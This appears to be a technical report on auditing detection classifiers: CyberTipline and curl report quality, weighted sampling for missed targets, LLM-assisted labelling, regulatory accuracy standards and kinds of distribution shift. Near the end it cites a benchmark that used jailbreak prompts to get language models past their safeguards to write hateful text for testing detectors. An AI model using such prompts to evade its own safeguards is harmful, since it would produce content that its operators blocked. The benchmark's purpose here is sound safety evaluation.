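Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half of the CyberTipline's total, so a change in its procedures can alter the whole system's workload. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC found consistency and quality problems in nearly 1.2 million Meta reports about online enticement and child sex trafficking, many of which the police could not pursue. NCMEC also objected to duplicates, violent content unrelated to child exploitation, and false positives from a classifier that looks for users who lie about their age.

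In its reply, Meta (2026) called this account incomplete and cited more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024, but it confirmed several details. When Meta began scanning more of Instagram in mid-2025, NCMEC and the police received a wave of duplicates and near-duplicates, which Meta says it has since stopped. Investigators had also told Meta that it did not explain in its reports why it believed a self-declared adult was a child, so they could not persuade a judge to approve a request for records. Meta now includes more of the conversation and marks reports in which the classifier's output is the only sign that the user is a minor.

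A tip that the police cannot use may still be correct. The classifier may be right about a child's age even when the report gives a judge no reason to believe the classification. Similarly, Amazon's 4,376 confirmed images were targets, although nobody could act on the original reports. An operator who files unusable tips and false alarms together under "rejected" will underestimate prevalence and may blame the classifier for a fault in the report form.

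Legislation has also changed the counts. Since 2024, the REPORT Act has required US companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. Companies' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC considers the new number a more realistic picture of what was already happening.

Meta and NCMEC then created a separate category for reports of less serious sexual messages to children, which NCMEC was supposed to pass on for information only. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC sent these reports straight to police task forces until Meta discovered it in January 2026. Excluding reports about abuse images, fixing the error cut the number reaching the task forces by about 45%, although nothing had changed online.

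A falling count can be just as misleading. Meta attributes much of the 2024 drop in CyberTipline reports to "batching", which groups copies of a viral image into a single report. Encryption can also lower the count, by making abuse harder to detect. Internal documents in a New Mexico trial against Meta included an estimate that encrypting Messenger by default would affect the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of abuse material (Fortune, 2026).

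### The collapse and recovery of curl's confirmed rate

Curl receives few enough security reports that its maintainers can assess every one, so they know how many are valid as well as how many arrive. In the first five and a half years of the project's bug bounty, which began in April 2019, they received 477 reports. They confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, about 15%, and classed another 92 as ordinary bugs. The confirmed share fell below 5% in 2025. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg links this drop to AI slop and to a decline in the quality of the other reports, and says AI had probably misled their writers too.

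Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. With one genuine vulnerability in every twenty reports, finding each one took at least 30 person-hours.

At that time, style was a useful clue. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk in which Stenberg listed the signs: excessive politeness, flawless English, great length and bullet points in every paragraph. But a report could also look technically convincing. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 handling and included output from a debugger session, but the session was fake and the function the report named did not exist in curl.

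Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved from the HackerOne platform to GitHub. It found GitHub unsuitable and returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty. Stenberg says the change in the reports began with that return. By April the confirmed rate had recovered to its old level, although almost every report now involved AI.

### Why an AI style no longer predicted a worthless report

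A clue such as style helps identify worthless reports only if it is more common in them than in genuine ones. Style was such a clue in 2025, when AI-written reports were mostly wrong and many good researchers still wrote their own. In autumn 2026, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that hundreds of reports had arrived within a few months and that every one involved AI to some extent. If every report, genuine or worthless, has the same feature, that feature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a report is genuine.

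Better models, the end of the bounty and the change of platform could each explain the recovery, and they came so close together that curl's figures cannot fully separate their effects. The change of platform is the least convincing explanation, because curl received both the bad reports of 2025 and the good ones of spring 2026 through HackerOne. The platform could be responsible only if HackerOne had changed its own screening in between.

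The bounty is a more plausible explanation, since rewards of up to $10,000 gave people a reason to submit invented flaws. But HackerOne's figures showed that report volume at other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's climbed. An audience member at Stenberg's talk described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty. Stenberg posted on 4 February that ending the payments might not make much difference, although four days without them was too short a time to tell.

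Better models can explain the rise in good reports, which the end of the bounty cannot. Removing the reward might discourage bad reports, but there is no obvious reason why it would lead more people to send good ones. By November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the 87 from nearly seven years of the bounty. Reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce. Stenberg had found more than 100 bugs with AI tools before the recovery, so the change in the spring may also have come partly from more reporters having good tools and using them competently.

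### What curl's later figures measure

In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software. The curl project had asked to join the service. Its maintainers confirmed five of the vulnerabilities (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

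The 11% alone is weak evidence of a decline from April. Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, compared with about a third of the reports in the bounty's early years. Curl had also begun to raise its standard for the lowest severity level, so a flaw that counted as a vulnerability in April might count as a bug in November. With only 45 findings, a source with a long-run confirmed rate anywhere from about 4% to 24% could plausibly produce five confirmed ones.

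Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to submit flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub and to use HackerOne only for serious ones. If a minor flaw arrives on HackerOne, the maintainers close the report as "informative" and ask for it to be resubmitted on GitHub. They could quickly place more than 90% of recent years' submissions below high severity. Curl's confirmed rate on HackerOne alone would therefore fall sharply, and adding the two platforms together would count some flaws twice, once as a rejection.

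Stenberg no longer calls the reports "slop", because they are usually accurate, though much too long. The maintainers are still overloaded. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an October release with fixes for 22 flaws. For a gate like this, a higher confirmed rate means more work per report, because fixing a genuine flaw and publishing an advisory takes more work than refusing a bad report.

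### Changing what people submit

Both kinds of report surged because sending one took far less work than handling it. Amazon could file a million unchecked matches automatically, and a curl reporter could generate a long report with one prompt. An operator can try to shift some of that work back to senders before the classifier scores anything.

Curl's experience suggests that rules based on honesty or identity do little when reporters are anonymous. The project added a question about whether the reporter had used AI. People answered truthfully for three or four reports, then stopped admitting they had used it. Anyone the project banned could open a new account the next day. Stenberg also rejected a submission fee, partly because international payments are a burden to manage and partly because a fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

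Requiring something that the recipient can test is more promising. Curl has had less trouble with proposed code changes because some 200 automated jobs check each one before a maintainer spends any time on it. Security reports can't be checked as thoroughly, but an operator can require a demonstration and run it. Reading the reporter's own output is not enough because it can be faked, as the debugger session was.

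Pressure works better on companies because they cannot simply come back under another name. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists what eight of them had changed by August 2026. Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports include the file and its source address. The committee credits its inquiry, which opened in April, but that cannot be the whole explanation because NCMEC had already seen significant improvements from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in the early months of the year.

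These changes also distort the operator's statistics. If Amazon's review removes a million false reports a year, the share of genuine ones in the CyberTipline will rise without any change in abuse. Some improvements add duplicates. X.AI, for example, resubmitted all its past reports with fuller information about users, and the system will count both versions unless it links them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* describes how Discord will combine reports into 12-hour batches, which reduces the count for the same number of incidents. An operator should record the date of every such change next to the monthly totals.

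### A checklist for the intake form

| Field | What to record | Case in which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Organisation or account, and the channel it used | One company sent 78% of the AI-marked tips |
| Detection method | User report, hash match, classifier or manual search, with the threshold and whether a person checked the item | Amazon's matches were loose and unreviewed |
| Role of AI | What AI did, who made that judgement, and "unknown" as an allowed answer | One checkbox covered training data, prompts and finished images |
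| Duplicates | A link to any earlier report of the same item, including resubmissions | Meta's wider scan, X.AI's corrections, curl's two platforms |
| Confirmed outcome | Target, useful non-target, other non-target or not yet checked, whether anyone could act on it, and the definition in force | Curl raised its standard for a vulnerability |

The operator should fill in as much of this as possible automatically, because submitters will leave fields blank or answer them strategically. The operator can record the channel and time of arrival without the submitter's help, and can find many of the duplicates by hash matching. Duplicates are common. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Linking copies is better than deleting them, since a familiar image from a new account may lead to another offender. Linking also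 lets the operator count both reports and distinct items.

The fields are most useful in combination. Suppose the 4,000,000 synthetic items in the hypothetical queue all arrive through one new channel. A table of outcomes by channel would show precision unchanged at 31% in the old intake and no true alerts from the new channel, so the operator would know within weeks where the false alarms came from. If the synthetic items arrive through the same accounts as everything else, counts by channel will not isolate them.

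## Measuring precision and missed targets with labelled samples

Reviewers mostly see flagged items, so a table of outcomes by channel cannot show how many targets the classifier missed. To estimate that, the operator also has to pay people to review a random sample of unflagged items.

### What reviewing only alerts leaves out

Statisticians call labels "selective" when an earlier decision determines which items get labelled. Epidemiologists call the resulting error verification bias. Doctors mostly give a definitive test to patients whose first test was positive, so they seldom learn which illnesses the first test missed. In version A, reviewers who checked every alert could calculate the classifier's precision of 8.3%, but their records would look the same whether it had missed 100 targets or 10,000.

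Even the precision figure is wrong if reviewers choose which alerts to check. Under the equal-variance assumption, about 26% of the 28,800 highest-scoring alerts in version A are true, three times the share among all alerts, so checking only those would overstate precision.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that looks for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch the judge raised no alerts, so an operator could not estimate the number of defects by correcting the alert count for the judge's known error rates.

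Retraining a classifier on these records carries their gaps into the next version. If the operator of version A treats every unflagged item as a non-target, the 1,000 missed targets enter the training set with the wrong label. These are the targets that the classifier is already worst at recognising. The retrained classifier gives similar targets lower scores, so even fewer of them reach a reviewer. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) describes the general problem: where targets exist but nobody has observed them, the training data seem to contain abundant evidence that there are none.

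Treating unreviewed alerts as targets causes the opposite error. In version A, 92% of those labels would be wrong, and the wrong ones would share whatever led the classifier to flag them. Huang and colleagues passed random noise through their price detector's acceptance rule. The average price curve of the accepted noise had the same shape as that of the detector's false events, though at a lower level. A model trained on such examples would partly learn the rule that selected them.

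A test set drawn from the same records would hide the damage. It contains only targets that the old classifier flagged, so the old classifier's true positive rate on it would be 100%. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged items corrects this, provided the operator doesn't use the same labels for training and testing. For example, the operator can train on one month's audit and test on the next month's.

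### How to run an audit

1. Define the population, for example every item that reached the classifier in June. Decide whether copies count separately, and save each item's score, source and time of arrival.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged items and another from the unflagged ones, and record each item's probability of selection.
3. Mix the two samples and hide the scores from the people who label them, since a reviewer who sees a high score will be readier to call an item a target. A second reviewer should check every item that the first calls a target.
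4. Weight each label by the number of items it represents, which is one divided by its probability of selection.
5. Report each result with an interval.

Suppose the operator of version A labels 1,000 of the 108,800 flagged items and 10,000 of the 4,891,200 unflagged ones. Each flagged label represents about 109 items and each unflagged label about 489. In a typical audit, the operator finds 83 targets in the flagged sample and two in the unflagged sample. The weighted totals are about 9,000 targets caught and 980 missed, for a true positive rate of 90%. Without the weights, the operator would calculate 83 out of 85, or 98%.

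The second check in step 3 matters most for the unflagged sample. If reviewers mislabel one in 1,000 non-targets as a target, they will add about ten false misses to the two real ones. Reviewers can also overlook real targets, and operators can measure how often this happens by using known test items.

### How many labels it takes to find misses

Measuring precision takes fairly few labels. If 1,000 flagged items are labelled and 83 are targets, the 95% interval for precision is about 7% to 10%. Misses are much harder to estimate because only about one unflagged item in 4,900 is a target. Finding two targets in a sample of 10,000 unflagged items is consistent with about 120 to 3,500 misses overall, and so with a true positive rate of 72% to 99%.

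About one audit in eight would find no targets among the 10,000 sampled unflagged items. The classifier could still have missed some. If three in every 10,000 unflagged items were targets, a random sample of 10,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. This gives the rule of three, which states that when *n* random labels include no targets, the upper 95% limit on the share of targets is about 3/*n*. Here the limit is 0.03% of 4.89 million items, or roughly 1,470 misses.

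To estimate the number of missed targets to within 20%, the operator would need to find about 96 of them, which would take around 470,000 labels, or 7,800 hours at one minute each. A monthly audit of 10,000 unflagged items is still worth having because it can reveal a large drop in the true positive rate. If that rate fell to 50%, reviewers would expect to find about ten targets in the sample instead of two.

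### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed targets tend to have scores just below the threshold, so labelling items there finds more of them. If we again assume that the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the 400,000 highest-scoring unflagged items in version A contain 800 of the 1,000 missed targets, and the other 4.49 million contain 200. The table shows four ways of dividing 10,000 labels between these two groups. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

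| Labels near the threshold | Labels elsewhere | Standard error of estimated misses | Upper limit on misses elsewhere if the audit finds none there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 820 (simple random sample) | 9,180 | 700 | 1,470 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 490 | 2,700 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 700 | 6,700 |
| 9,500 | 500 | 1,350 | 27,000 |

An even split of the labels reduces the standard error as much as doubling a simple random sample would. The group near the threshold holds 80% of the misses, but giving it 80% of the labels removes the whole gain, because each label elsewhere then represents so many items that a single target found there adds more than 2,200 to the estimate. When targets are rare, the most efficient sampling rate is proportional to the square root of an item's chance of being a target. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) gives a more general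 rule based on the expected size of the prediction error, and notes that this error is unknown before labelling, so operators have to approximate it.

In a simulated task with rare positives, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) took 60 items from each of ten score bands. The variance of the estimated recall was almost three times smaller than with simple random sampling. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025), which estimates the number of Swedish hate crimes, shows the risk of sampling from separate groups when positives are rare. When a group's sample contained no hate crimes, the estimate for that group was zero, and a single hate crime made the estimate jump, so the estimates clustered around two different values. With the even split in version A, about four in five audits would find no positives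 in the low-scoring group, and their estimates would tend to be too low.

The last column of the table matters most when the intake is changing. Targets from a new image generator may resemble nothing in the training data and receive very low scores. An audit that mostly samples items near the threshold is unlikely to find them, so the operator should decide how many low-scoring misses would be unacceptable and label enough low-scoring items to detect that many.

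Sampling by source can help too. In version A, 80% of the unflagged items are synthetic non-targets, so they make up most of a simple random sample. If all the synthetic items arrived through one new channel, labelling 10,000 unflagged items from the old intake would reveal about ten misses instead of two. The new channel would still need its own sample, because the operator doesn't know that it contains no targets.

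### Adding labels from a language model

A language model can label far more items than people can, but its labels contain errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to use them without assuming that they are right. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the model's overall figure:

> estimated share of targets = model's share over all items + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

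Suppose the model labels 3.0% of a large queue as targets. In the random sample, it labels 3.2% as targets and people label 2.0%. The correction is −1.2 percentage points, so the estimated share of targets in the queue is 1.8%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, provided the human-labelled items are a random sample of the same population. Labels from last quarter don't meet this condition if the intake has since changed. The model must also be independent of the data used for the estimate, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes, and it no longer is if an operator adjusts the prompt until the model agrees with the audit labels. If the operator sampled some items more heavily, the correction needs the same weights as any other audit result.

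A poor model can make the estimate less precise, however. The tuned version guards against this by multiplying the model's contribution by a number, λ:

> estimated share of targets = people's share in the sample + λ × (model's share over the other items − model's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives essentially the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable λ makes the variance no larger than with human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that, for yes-or-no labels, the best λ gives the smallest variance achievable in large samples.

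Their variance formulas show that a model may help little when targets are very rare. Suppose a language model labels all the unflagged items in version A, recognises 80% of the missed targets, and wrongly labels one non-target in 1,000. With 10,000 human labels, the original method has a standard error of about 1,580 misses, more than twice the 700 from human labels alone. In a typical sample, the model wrongly labels ten items as targets and there are only two real targets, so the correction is noisier than the quantity it corrects. The best λ is about 0.14 and reduces the standard error only to 660, as much as another 1,300 human labels would. If the model's false positive rate were one in 10,000, the standard error would fall to about 500.

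The operator could make better use of the first model by having people check all 5,700 or so unflagged items that it marks as targets. This would recover 800 of the missed targets. The operator could then use the remaining 4,300 labels on a random sample of the other unflagged items. The standard error would then be about 480.

Model errors can also create false differences between parts of the intake. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. One model, Claude Haiku, flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. Overall agreement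 with human labels didn't reveal the problem, but 1,000 well-chosen human labels were enough to rule out the false trend.

Yue and Vance also found that the tuned method's 95% intervals can be far too narrow in small samples. In their worst case, the intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time, because a small uniform sample rarely included the few comments that most affected the result. Auditing for rare targets with a small uniform sample has the same weakness.

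A labeller's error rates can depend on which AI model produced an item. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge other models' answers to biology questions. Each judge's score was its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so guessing would score zero. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Error rates measured on one model's output may therefore be badly wrong for another's.

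### How Pinterest measures harmful content every day

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy, so widely viewed images count for more. A hotline would usually count items instead, because an abuse image matters even if only one person has received it.

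Pinterest samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, with a small minimum so that every viewed item can be chosen. This sample contained six to eleven times as many violations as one drawn by views alone. The system weights each item by its probability of selection, so a worse risk score should make the estimate less precise without biasing it. When a simulation made the score much worse, the interval became 63% wider and the bias stayed below 0.3%. Raising the score to the fourth power also made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself, because it favoured high scores too strongly.

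At Pinterest, a language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of its work. Pinterest normally publishes the prevalence estimate from the model's labels uncorrected. It corrects the estimate if the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or if the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. As with alerts, false positives distort the estimate most when violations are rare.

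The tenth-of-prevalence rule is sensible, but it is hard to confirm that it has been met. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.01%. To establish that by the rule of three, people would have to check 30,000 randomly chosen non-violating items and find no false positives. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much error its published trends might contain.

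With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. When a larger change triggers an alert, the system labels the same items again, and experts check the ones that most affect the result. Ambiguous cases and changing topics often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, according to Dobi and colleagues, and more labels alone would not solve that problem.

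### Repeating the audit

A control chart helps an operator distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. It plots a measurement over time against two limits, usually three standard errors above and below its normal value. The operator should set the limits using a period when the gate was working well, and shouldn't recalculate them automatically, or they will shift along with a slow decline and the chart won't reveal it.

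The alert rate requires no labels, so the operator can plot it daily. Before the flood, the hypothetical classifier flags 2.9% of items. In version A the rate falls to 2.2%, even though the number of alerts almost quadruples, because targets are a smaller share of the intake. In version B it rises to 4.6%. An operator who watches only for a higher alert rate will miss version A, so the chart needs an upper and a lower limit. The number of alerts also needs a chart.

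Measuring precision takes a small random sample of alerts, perhaps 400 a week. With a normal precision of 31%, the limits are about 24% and 38%. Version A's 8.3% would fall outside them in the first week. A slip to 27% would cross the lower limit in only about one week in nine. The operator should therefore also use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations from week to week.

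Monthly figures for misses are too noisy to chart usefully. Twelve monthly audits of 10,000 unflagged items each would together find about 25 targets in version A, which would narrow the estimate to roughly 660 to 1,500 misses a month if nothing changed during the year. The operator can't wait a year after a known change, so a new classifier version, threshold, intake channel or widely used image generator calls for an extra audit.

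Operators should report results separately for each source and, where known, each generator. Items with an unknown generator need their own category, because excluding them would remove the items that are hardest to trace. Small categories have wide confidence intervals, and an operator who compares 20 of them at the 95% level should expect about one apparent change by chance.

The correct label for some items arrives late. A security team may take weeks to confirm a flaw, and an identity checker may learn of a fraud only when the victim complains. The operator should group results by the date an item arrived and mark unresolved cases as pending. Suppose that of 400 sampled alerts, 100 are confirmed, 260 are rejected and 40 are pending. Precision is between 25% and 35%, depending on how the pending cases turn out. Dropping the pending cases would give 28%, which is right only if they resemble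 the resolved ones, and difficult cases often don't. When experts still disagree after a full review, the operator can report the same kind of range.

### What regulators ask for

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can order a platform to use accredited technology to detect terrorism or child sexual abuse content. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September. The May draft of these standards, Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), does not set a maximum error rate. Assessors award five, one or no points for a developer's evidence on each question, and the developer needs at least 80% of the available points on performance metrics.

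Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) gives five sample questions on those metrics. The false positive rate is the only mandatory figure. For full marks, a developer must also supply the mean and variance of all relevant metrics, break down false positives by type of content, and have the results independently verified. Another question asks for studies over time, preferably longer than a year. A developer could reach 80% with full marks on four questions and none on the fifth, which could be the one about studies over time, though a separate standard also covers consistent performance over time.

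It is sensible to require the false positive rate, but a platform can't work out from that rate alone what share of its alerts will be true or how many targets the tool will miss. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom also rejected mandatory independent testing, so developers can submit results from different datasets that buyers can't compare directly.

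The National Crime Agency asked for detection tools to be tested on sets with an explicit ratio of illegal to benign content, and for any independent testing to cover real, synthetic and partly synthetic images. In *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026), Ofcom agrees that the tools will mostly encounter benign content but declines to fix a ratio, arguing that it could not easily tell whether developers had run prescribed tests honestly. A platform that has to use an accredited tool will therefore still need to audit a random sample of its own intake to learn the tool's precision on that content and how many targets it misses.

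## Identifying which kind of shift has occurred

An audit measures how the classifier performs now, and the kind of shift determines how much older evidence is still usable. If only prevalence has changed, the true and false positive rates from last year's validation still apply, and the operator can use them with the new prevalence to calculate current precision. If targets or non-targets look different, those rates may be wrong, and any precision calculated from them may be wrong too.

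### Four kinds of shift

Let *x* be the information the classifier has about an item and *y* be whether the item is a target. P(y) is the prevalence of targets, P(x | y) is the distribution of *x* within each class, and P(y | x) is the probability that an item with a given *x* is a target.

| Shift | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | P(x given y) | P(y) | A fraud ring sends an identity checker ten times as many impostors of the usual kind |
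| Covariate shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | More applicants have old phones and send blurred selfies, but a selfie with a given look is as likely as before to come from an impostor |
| Concept shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A new law makes fully synthetic abuse images illegal, and a hotline goes on receiving the same images |
| Class-conditional shift | Nothing in particular; prevalence may or may not change | P(x given y) | Genuine security reports start to arrive in an AI style |

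*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that only some definitions of child sexual abuse material cover images that depict no real child, so the concept-shift example could easily arise. Curl's decision to raise its standard for what counts as a vulnerability was also a concept shift.

Papers define "concept shift" differently. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, follows a popular taxonomy in which the term also covers a change in what the classes look like while their prevalence stays constant. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses the term only for cases where the inputs stay the same, as in the table.

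Label shift and covariate shift are easy to confuse, but they affect a probability score differently. When targets become rarer under label shift, an image with given features becomes less likely to be a target, so a score calibrated before the shift is now too high. Under covariate shift that probability stays the same, so in principle the score needs no correction.

Covariate shift can still make the scores miscalibrated. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.3 to two kinds of item, and 50% of the first kind and 10% of the second are targets. If the two kinds are equally common, 30% of items with that score are targets and the classifier is calibrated. If the second kind becomes three times as common as the first, only 20% are targets, even though the share of targets within each kind hasn't changed. Tasche proves that covariate shift carries over from items to scores only if the score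 keeps all the information in the item that bears on its class. Label shift always carries over, which is one reason operators like to assume it.

Label shift also requires the old labelled data to include every class in the new intake (*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, 2018). A gate with only two classes almost always meets this condition, even when the old data has no examples of a new kind of target. The first deepfake videos an identity checker receives, for example, still belong to the class "target", so they appear as a class-conditional shift.

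### Why a synthetic flood breaks label shift

Each class is a mixture of real and synthetic items. If *s* is the synthetic share of non-targets, then

> false positive rate = (1 − s) × rate on real non-targets + s × rate on synthetic non-targets

The same holds for the true positive rate and, more generally, for the distribution of scores in each class. A flood of synthetic inputs changes *s*. Unless the classifier scores real and synthetic non-targets alike, the score distribution for non-targets then changes too, even if neither kind of item has changed.

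Version B of the hypothetical queue is a case of this. For simplicity, treat the whole original intake as real.

| Cell | Items a month | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 10,000 | 0.90 | 9,000 |
| Real non-targets | 990,000 | 0.02 | 19,800 |
| Synthetic non-targets | 4,000,000 | 0.05 | 200,000 |
| All | 5,000,000 | 0.046 | 228,800 |

Real non-targets look exactly as they did before the flood, but they are now only a fifth of all non-targets. An operator who knew the new prevalence of 0.2% and assumed label shift would plan for version A's 108,800 alerts at 8.3% precision. The reviewers would instead receive 228,800 alerts at 3.9% precision.

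Version A is consistent with label shift even though its new items are synthetic. If the classifier gives these items the same spread of scores as the old non-targets, its error rates don't change, even if a person could tell the two groups apart at once. A replacement classifier that relies on other features might score them differently, so the operator would have to check again after switching.

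Targets are also a mix of real and synthetic items, although the hypothetical flood adds no targets. Suppose a classifier catches 92% of real targets and 72% of synthetic ones. If 10% of targets are synthetic, its true positive rate is 0.90. If half are synthetic, the rate is 0.82, and the classifier misses 1,800 of every 10,000 targets instead of 1,000. It still performs as well on each kind of target as before, and the people who built and tested it made no mistake.

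*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) formalizes the case in which the cells hold steady. It assumes that P(x | y, z) is fixed while P(y | z) changes, where *z* is a known feature that divides the items into groups. In its medical example, people of a given age who have a disease keep the same symptoms, while the disease becomes more or less common at that age. If *z* is whether an item is real or synthetic, an operator that knows each item's origin could treat the real and synthetic items as separate label-shift problems.

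A new image generator or language model can change the flag rates within the cells. If the synthetic items in version B came from a new generator whose output the classifier flagged at a rate of 0.08 instead of 0.05, alerts would rise to 348,800 and precision would fall to 2.6%, even with the same numbers of real and synthetic items. Splitting the intake by origin wouldn't protect the operator from this, because the "synthetic" category combines output from different generators.

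### Image classifiers on real and AI-made images

Whether this matters depends on how differently classifiers treat real and synthetic items. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the same image classifiers on both. They searched for unsafe content in LAION-5B, a huge index of web images, and in Lexica, a gallery of AI-made images, mostly from Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the results, and 10,146 images remained after unclear ones were removed. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores on images in the sexual category.

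| Classifier | Training images | F1 on web images | F1 on AI-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-made | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 |

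The first three classifiers are specialised filters, and all did worse on AI-made images. The one trained on AI-made images did better. This is consistent with Qu and colleagues' explanation, which is that the training images differ from the test images, but a single classifier trained on AI-made images is weak evidence.

F1 also depends on prevalence, and 69% of the web images in this category were unsafe, compared with 61% of the AI-made ones. With unchanged error rates, this difference could have lowered the three filters' scores to no less than about 0.78, 0.73 and 0.61, assuming each filter did at least as well as guessing. The first two scores clearly fell further. NudeNet's drop is barely larger than prevalence could explain, and with about 500 images in each set, the rest of the drop could well be due to chance.

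The problem is worse for "shocking" images. Q16, another classifier trained only on real images, had an F1 of 0.630 on web images in this category and 0.836 on AI-made ones, but 27% of the web images were unsafe, compared with 72% of the AI-made images. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.27 on both sets would have F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.84. Q16's error rates may therefore have been the same on both sets, as label shift predicts, despite the large apparent improvement in F1.

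To find out what caused the declines, Qu and colleagues looked at the images the classifiers got wrong. Many of the AI-made ones were artistic in style or were grids of several small pictures. They then took real unsafe images that the classifiers had recognised and made oil-painting and grid versions of them. Recognition generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. This is better evidence than comparing the two sets because the content stays the same, but it rests on 17 original images. The classifiers had also recognised all of the originals, so their results could only get worse.

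These results are now mainly of historical interest, because image generators have improved a great deal since 2024 and results on an oil-painting style don't show how classifiers would handle large numbers of convincing photographs. Two tests from 2026 used only AI-made images, so they don't show whether classifiers do better on real ones. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), Stable Diffusion's filter agreed with human labels on 59.0% of 400 images, MultiHeaded (there called "Unsafe Diffusion") on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%.

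A classifier can miss many cases even with 89.2% agreement. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports human labels for 1,500 images from five generators, of which about 12% were sexual, counting mild cases. OpenAI's service had a precision of 98.2% on sexual content but caught only 30.4% of it. That is roughly one false alarm and 127 misses, so the service would have agreed with the human labels on about 91% of the images while missing most of the sexual ones.

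### Hate speech detectors on text from newer models

Text provides clearer evidence of a shift within a cell. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to write positive, neutral and hostile texts about 34 identity groups, sometimes with "jailbreak" prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Three of the researchers labelled the results, leaving 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 others. The team then ran eight hate speech detectors on all of them.

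The detectors often did much worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from its predecessor, GPT-3.5. F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.621 for Perspective, Google's service for scoring abusive comments, and from 0.905 to 0.658 for OpenAI's moderation service. It hardly changed for another detector, TweetHate (0.840 to 0.824). A new generator can therefore produce a large shift for one classifier and almost none for another.

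These F1 scores also reflect a change in prevalence, but Shen and colleagues report a figure that doesn't depend on it. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, so its false positive rate rose from 18.5% to 53.7%. The F1 scores and the numbers of texts imply that it caught about 94% of the hateful texts from GPT-3.5 and about 98% of those from GPT-4. The whole decline therefore came from false positives, which would have given a moderation team more texts to review without causing it to miss more hateful ones.

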